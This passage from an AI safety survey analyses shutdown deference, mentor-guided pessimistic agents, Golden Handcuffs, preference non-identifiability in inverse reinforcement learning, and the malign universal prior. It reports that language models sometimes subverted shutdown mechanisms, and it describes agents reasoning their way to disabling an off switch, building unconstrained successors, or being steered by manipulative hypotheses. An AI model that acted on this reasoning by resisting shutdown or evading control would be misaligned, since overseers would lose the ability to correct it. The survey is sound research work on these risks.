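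### Doubts about the machine's own updating

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent can't expect to do worse by getting free information before it decides. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.

Neth argues that a realistic AI system can't be certain it will update by exact conditioning, which is intractable in general and sometimes uncomputable. Approximating Bayes' rule doesn't restore the theorem that an agent should never refuse free information, because any positive probability of updating wrongly makes refusal rational in some situations.

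For example, suppose the travel assistant thinks the hotel is good with probability 0.9. It can read an accurate report before booking, but with probability r it would misread it and do the opposite of what it should. Reading the report is worth 0.9 − r, and booking at once is worth 0.8, so the assistant should refuse to read if r is above 0.1. If it were 0.99 confident, it should refuse if r is above 0.01.

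This argument applies when the machine processes the answer and then decides. If the client's "no" cuts the power directly, the shutdown works even if the machine updates incorrectly. Neth notes that even then, misleading answers can remove the machine's incentive to defer.

### When the machine has learned enough

Another objection is that deference is temporary. In the hotel example with a rational client, the gain from asking is 1 − p, so it shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.05, the assistant stops asking when p passes 0.95. If its probabilities are accurate, fewer than 5% of the bookings it makes without asking will be bad.

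An assistant with an approximate posterior can stop asking too early. Suppose the exact odds that the hotel is good are 9 to 1, but the assistant started from even odds and mistakenly counted the evidence twice, which squares the odds to 81 to 1. Its belief that the hotel is good is then about 0.988 instead of 0.9. The exact gain from asking is 0.1, twice the penalty for asking, but the assistant calculates a gain of 0.012 and books without asking.

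A machine may stop deferring to people before it learns U if it expects to learn U some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their model. If the robot could learn U elsewhere, it might disable the off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. For example, an assistant that expects its client's old emails to reveal her preferences would have less reason to leave her in control, even before reading them.

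*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead proposes ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above every other goal, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh it. The paper cites an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Under this ranking, errors in the posterior over task preferences would no longer affect obedience. But the machine would still have to recognise the instruction, and the ranking is hard to learn from preference data.

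### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Agents with a mentor follow a rule for handing over control to the mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines such a rule with worst-case planning. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share s of its posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

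At each step, the agent also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers if the mentor's value under these models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It always defers if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the models, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. They prove that with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They give no rate for either result.

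Their safety theorem concerns an event that has never happened, such as a type of catastrophe that nobody has thought to describe. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − s)/(c × w)

Here w is the prior of the true world, and c is the ratio of a "twin" world's prior to w. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever.

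Until the event happens, both worlds predict every observation equally well, so their relative odds don't change. The earlier argument about harm bounds showed that the true world's posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior, so the same is true of the twin's. If s is close enough to 1, the agent's set of models therefore includes the twin. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or defers.

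The share s may have to be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 5% limit on the probability of failure requires s = 0.99995. An approximation that misplaces 0.00005 of the posterior could drop the twin. If a network learns only from records in which the event never happened, it can omit the twin and fit those records equally well, because the twin and the true world give the same predictions for them.

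Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to get their result. They hope approximations will preserve the result in practice, but they don't prove that it holds for an approximate posterior.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces worst-case planning with a wider range of possible rewards. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L. So after a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

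The agent normally maximises expected discounted reward under a universal mixture. It hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or lower. To learn what the mentors can do, it also follows a randomly chosen mentor for periods that start at random. The probability that such a period starts at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step one million.

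Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. Over T steps, the number at which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The share of time it spends following mentors falls slowly to zero. With a discount of 0.9 per step, their bound allows the random periods to take up as much as 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

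The safety result again uses worlds that behave normally until some event and then become terrible. Suppose an action would cause an unprecedented event, and the mixture gives probability one in a million to a reward of −L forever afterwards. If L is 3 million, the value of taking that action is at most about 1 − 3 = −2. The optimising policy acts only when its best value is above −1, so it won't choose this action.

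In general, the optimising policy is never the first to trigger an event if

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each extra bit of K doubles the required L. Unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent, this guarantee has no probability of failure and doesn't depend on the prior of the true world. But it holds only if the mentors never cause the event themselves.

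The agent treats good surprises like bad ones. It may never reach an outcome that requires better performance than the mentors can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might then be unable to stop.

The agent isn't computable, and no program can always decide whether its value has fallen to −1. An approximation that left out the one-in-a-million disaster would differ from the exact posterior by only 10⁻⁶ in total variation distance, but could raise the estimated value of the forbidden action from −2 to nearly 1.

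### A margin that preserves deferral

Suwandi calculates how accurate a learned predictor must be to hand over control when the exact mixture would. The calculation covers episodes of fixed length with returns between −L and 1. Let b be the largest value of the earlier planning bound over all the policies the agent might consider, and let z be the largest amount by which the planner can underestimate the best value under the network. The two systems make the same decision about deferring if the exact best value is farther from the threshold than

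(L + 1) × b + z

A designer who cares most about never missing a deferral can raise the threshold by (L + 1) × b. The approximate agent then defers whenever the exact agent would, and sometimes when the exact agent wouldn't.

With L = 99 and b = 0.08, the threshold rises from −1 to 7. No return can exceed 1, so the agent always defers. It could act only if b were below 0.02.

Golden Handcuffs needs a much larger L to guard against complicated events. With L = 3 million, b must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷. If no policy takes actions more than ten times as often as the training policy did, this requires an excess training loss below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ bits. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles L, halves the permitted b and quarters the permitted loss. Suwandi cautions that this doesn't show a larger L makes a real agent less safe, because L also changes the values and the agent's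 choices.

### Unusual histories

The agent is most likely to need a mentor in situations that were rare in training. Suwandi proves that after a history with probability p under the training policy, the network's excess loss from that point on can be as large as η/p, where η is its excess loss over whole episodes. If η is 0.001 bits and p is 0.001, the excess loss can be one bit.

A small example shows that the division by p is unavoidable. Suppose a warning light comes on in one episode in a million, and the network predicts that frequency correctly. After the warning, the exact mixture assigns probability 1 to the next signal being 0, but the network assigns it 1/2. The total excess loss is one millionth of a bit, despite the large error after the warning. If a history never occurs in training, the training loss puts no bound on the network's error after that history.

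The errors on rare histories count toward the same total, so they can't all be as large as possible. If a rule checks each episode at most once, the average excess loss at those checks, weighted by how often training reached them, is at most η. The loss in any particular rare case can still be large.

### The same deferrals, a different outcome

An approximate agent can defer exactly when it should and still cause harm when it acts. Suwandi returns to the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, in which a tiny prediction error switches the agent to the opposite action. Both actions are worth 0.5 under the exact mixture, so with a deferral threshold of 0, neither the exact agent nor the approximate one defers.

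In one of the two worlds, the approximate agent always fails where the exact agent always succeeds, no matter how small the network's training error becomes.

Golden Handcuffs doesn't rule out the failure in this example, because the mixture gives the failing action a value of 0.5, well above the threshold. The raised threshold offers more protection against an event that would push the exact value to −1 or below. If the network's estimate for an action is above −1 + (L + 1) × b, the action's exact value is above −1, so the agent won't choose an action that causes such an event. Suwandi leaves open a full extension to Golden Handcuffs, partly because that agent has no fixed horizon and its mixture can lose probability.

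In practice, the raised threshold can also make the agent defer every time. This happens if training never included the action that causes the event, because b is then 1 for any policy that takes that action. The designer could exclude all policies that training covered poorly, but the agent could then try little that its training policy hadn't.

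## Would an exact posterior be enough?

A raised deferral threshold allows for the gap between an approximate posterior and the exact one. A machine with unlimited computing power would have no such gap, but it could still fail to learn what a person wants, because evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give that evidence different probabilities.

### A posterior that never moves

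A client takes the train on about nine trips out of ten. The travel assistant considers two hypotheses, each of which combines a preference with a way of choosing:

- She prefers trains and picks the option she prefers 90% of the time. This has prior 0.7.
- She would be happier flying, but an old habit makes her take the train 90% of the time. This has prior 0.3.

After she takes a train, Bayes' rule gives

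P(prefers trains | train) = 0.7 × 0.9/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.7

A flight has probability 0.1 under both hypotheses, so observing one also leaves the posterior at 0.7, as does observing a million trips. If the right booking has utility 1 and the wrong one 0, the assistant keeps booking trains, with an expected utility of 0.7.

The assistant could ask her whether she likes flying, but her answer is also behaviour. Under one version of the second hypothesis, habit might make her defend trains when anyone asks. The answer is informative only if the designer assumes something about how her answers relate to her preferences.

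*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with choosing between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them and a physicist can use either. Preferences are different because a machine acts on them. A commenter gives the example of a person who avoids heroin but would want it after trying it. One hypothesis treats avoiding heroin as her preference, and another treats it as a mistake that a helpful machine should correct.

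### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. They assume the machine is given what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

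Any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always produces her actual behaviour. When many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer simpler ones, as Solomonoff's prior does. But these three pairs also fit perfectly and are all simple.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
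|---|---|---|
| Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copy her, including her mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Avoid doing what she does |

A short program can construct each of these pairs from the correct one. It applies the correct planner to the correct reward function to get her behaviour, then builds the new pair from that behaviour. So in any reasonable programming language, none of the three pairs can be much more complicated than the correct one.

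Another pair reverses her preferences. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward function R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Suppose the two sign changes add 3 bits to the program. Under a prior that halves with each bit, the reversed pair has at least an eighth of the correct pair's probability, and no observation can change that ratio.

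Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complicated than the three in the table. If it needed 100 more bits, an exact posterior would favour a wrong pair by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Their evidence for this conjecture is qualitative. A correct planner would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so her behaviour alone may not be enough to determine which of hers are.

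### Assumptions that could break the tie

People often agree about one another's preferences, although they face the same ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and propose giving machines a minimal set of them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests one candidate that may avoid the problem, a prior based on resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Such a prior would give little weight to the hypothesis that a person carefully works out what she wants and then does the opposite. It's less clear that it would exclude the second pair in the table, which describes someone who chooses perfectly with almost no thought. The designer would also have to penalise reward functions that are as complicated as the behaviour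 they explain.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a machine can infer some of a person's values from others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, the machine can infer that she values being vaccinated, and then that she values not having flu. This could help it predict her attitude to things she has never encountered, such as a scorpion in her bedroom. But each step assumes that Miriam chooses sensible means to her ends, so the method relies on a normative assumption too.

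### Small errors in the choice model

Even if the designer accepts such an assumption and uses a standard choice model, such as softmax, the model will still be slightly wrong about real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much damage this can do when the learner knows the person's behaviour exactly.

They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, and they describe 0.5 as very large. One of their theorems concerns the discount factor on later rewards. It covers the standard models, including softmax and perfect optimality:

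If the learner's assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the person's own, we cannot guarantee any upper bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one.

The theorem allows every possible reward function and applies to any environment in which actions affect what happens next.

An example shows why a tiny error can matter. Suppose a client's rewards include −100 for each step she stays at home, −1,000 for leaving, +900 for returning and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at home for ever is worth −100/(1 − 0.9) = −1,000, the same as leaving at once. Every other plan that starts at home also totals −1,000, so these rewards have no effect on her choices.

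An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values staying at −100/0.09 ≈ −1,111 and leaving at −1,000, so it treats the pattern as a reason to leave. Two clients whose rewards differ only by this pattern behave identically, so the assistant infers the same reward function for both and is wrong about at least one. Scaling up the pattern makes the error as large as we like, even if the assumed factor is 0.9001.

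Few people have rewards like these. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the result, but the designer would have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true one. They prove a similar theorem for small errors in the learner's model of how actions change the world.

They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For example, if a client takes trains on 50.1% of trips and the assistant measures 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference. This mistake may matter little to her, since she is almost indifferent. But the distance measure doesn't account for the strength of preferences, so it gives this reversal the same weight as any other.

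Other errors are harmless by the same measure. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that softmax inference tolerates any error in β, because the wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, provided the set of hypotheses includes the rescaled rewards. The travel assistant's original two hypotheses did not include them, so its posterior depended on β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a model of errorless choice tolerates no misspecification.

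For softmax, Skalse and Abate's general condition is that the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward function close to her true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an error of this kind and shows that the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does. The result covers a person who is slightly mistaken about her goal, but the wrong discount factor in the example above doesn't fit the condition.

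### People who are still learning

Most choice models also assume that a person already knows what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, a person tries actions and experiences the rewards, while an observer sees only the actions.

A no-regret learner's total regret grows sublinearly, so her average regret per choice approaches zero. A second kind of learner chooses by softmax from her current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values.

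| What the observer wants to predict | No-regret learner | Learner converging to softmax |
|---|---|---|
| An action that is nearly best | Proved | Conjectured |
| The softmax probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Proved |

"Impossible" means that for any method of prediction, some learner of that kind keeps the average error from falling to zero.

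The observer can find a good action for a no-regret learner by copying her previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret after 10,000 choices is at most 100, the observer's regret is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

The impossibility proof uses a client who takes the train every time. She has no regret if a train is worth 1 and a flight 0, or if both are worth 0.5. She behaves the same way in both cases, so any observer's average error must be at least 0.35 in one of them. This matters if circumstances change, such as when a strike stops the trains, because her record doesn't show whether she would rather fly or take a bus.

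A softmax learner reveals more because she never entirely stops choosing any option. The observer counts how often she takes each action and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Suppose β is 1 and a client takes trains on 30% of her first 100 trips, then on 70% of later trips, once she has learned she likes them. The true difference in value is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The observer estimates 0.66 after 1,000 trips and 0.83 after 10,000, because the first 100 trips become a smaller share of the record.

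In general, if the learner's total error over T choices grows as √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per choice falls to zero. The bound is weak when some action is very rare, and the conjectured guarantees would fix this. They matter less when there is only one situation to learn about, because if every reward estimate is off by at most e, choosing the wrong action loses at most 2e.

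*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) instead recovers what the learner currently believes. It assumes she follows a known type of algorithm, or one close to it, in which the probability of choosing an option depends on her estimate of its value and her uncertainty about that value. An observer who knows her prior and the noise in the rewards can calculate her uncertainty from how often she has tried each option.

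Suppose a client takes the train with probability 0.84 and a flight with probability 0.16. Under one version of the algorithm, her estimate for trains is one standard deviation above a common threshold, and her estimate for flights is one standard deviation below it. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for trains and 0.2 for flights, she believes trains are better by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

This calculation becomes unstable as she chooses one option more consistently. Raising the probability that she chooses a train from 0.9999 to 0.99999 moves her estimate from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations above the threshold. An observer would need a very long record of her choices to detect that change.

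True rewards are also hard to recover from a good learner, because she rarely tries inferior options. Petriconi and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error of 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times she tries an option. If n is ln T, where T is the total number of choices, the bound is 0.017 after a million choices and still 0.012 after a trillion.

### Manipulators inside the universal prior

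A universal prior avoids committing to one choice model, but Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that it creates a different danger. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings might want to influence other universes, including ones where someone makes important decisions with a universal prior. They could make their own universe output data that match what the decision-maker has seen, then switch to false data at a critical moment.

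The danger depends on which program is shorter. A program for the true data must specify our physics and then locate one sensor. The manipulators' program must specify their physics and a rule for reading its output, but the beings work out which sensor to imitate. Suppose the true program takes 500 bits and the manipulators' takes 490. Theirs then has 1,024 times the weight for as long as both fit the data, so the exact posterior would give more weight to the false prediction when it came.

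Solomonoff's error bound limits how often false predictions can occur, since each one counts against the program that made it. But a single false prediction could still lead to an irreversible decision.

In the forum exchange *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objects that the beings can't know which part of their universe's computation becomes output. In his example, the output rule has 80 instructions with three possibilities each, or about 10³⁸ combinations, and intelligence doesn't help the beings guess the right one. Christiano replies that the beings can ignore rules they can't influence and target many of the others at once. He adds that a rule that happens to read one ordinary camera is also extremely unlikely. The argument depends on which of these two tiny probabilities is larger, and neither Cohen nor Christiano calculates them.

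In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to accept that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff's prior has no built-in assumption that a computer inside the world is making the predictions, so under it, data from a robot's camera is no more natural than data from inside a star. Manipulators would target only decision-makers, which gives their hypothesis an advantage. But their universe must also be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

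Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry extends beyond this prior. Any AI system that concludes it is probably in a simulation might act to please the simulators, even if its users would assign that possibility a very different probability.

Approximation could reduce the danger or make it worse. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that manipulators must predict the behavior of the decision-maker's system with less computation than that system uses. An exact universal prior has no limit on its computation, but an approximation does. A reply in the discussion says that this needn't protect the approximation, because some algorithms are far more efficient than others at the same task.

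Commenters on Wyeth's post discuss limiting each program's length and running time. One argues that the usual error bounds still hold relative to the best program within the limits. Another replies that a time limit would probably exclude both our own universe and simulated civilisations, because simulating either takes an enormous amount of computation. The remaining programs would be fast predictors, and one might have goals of its own and predict accurately until a false prediction served them.
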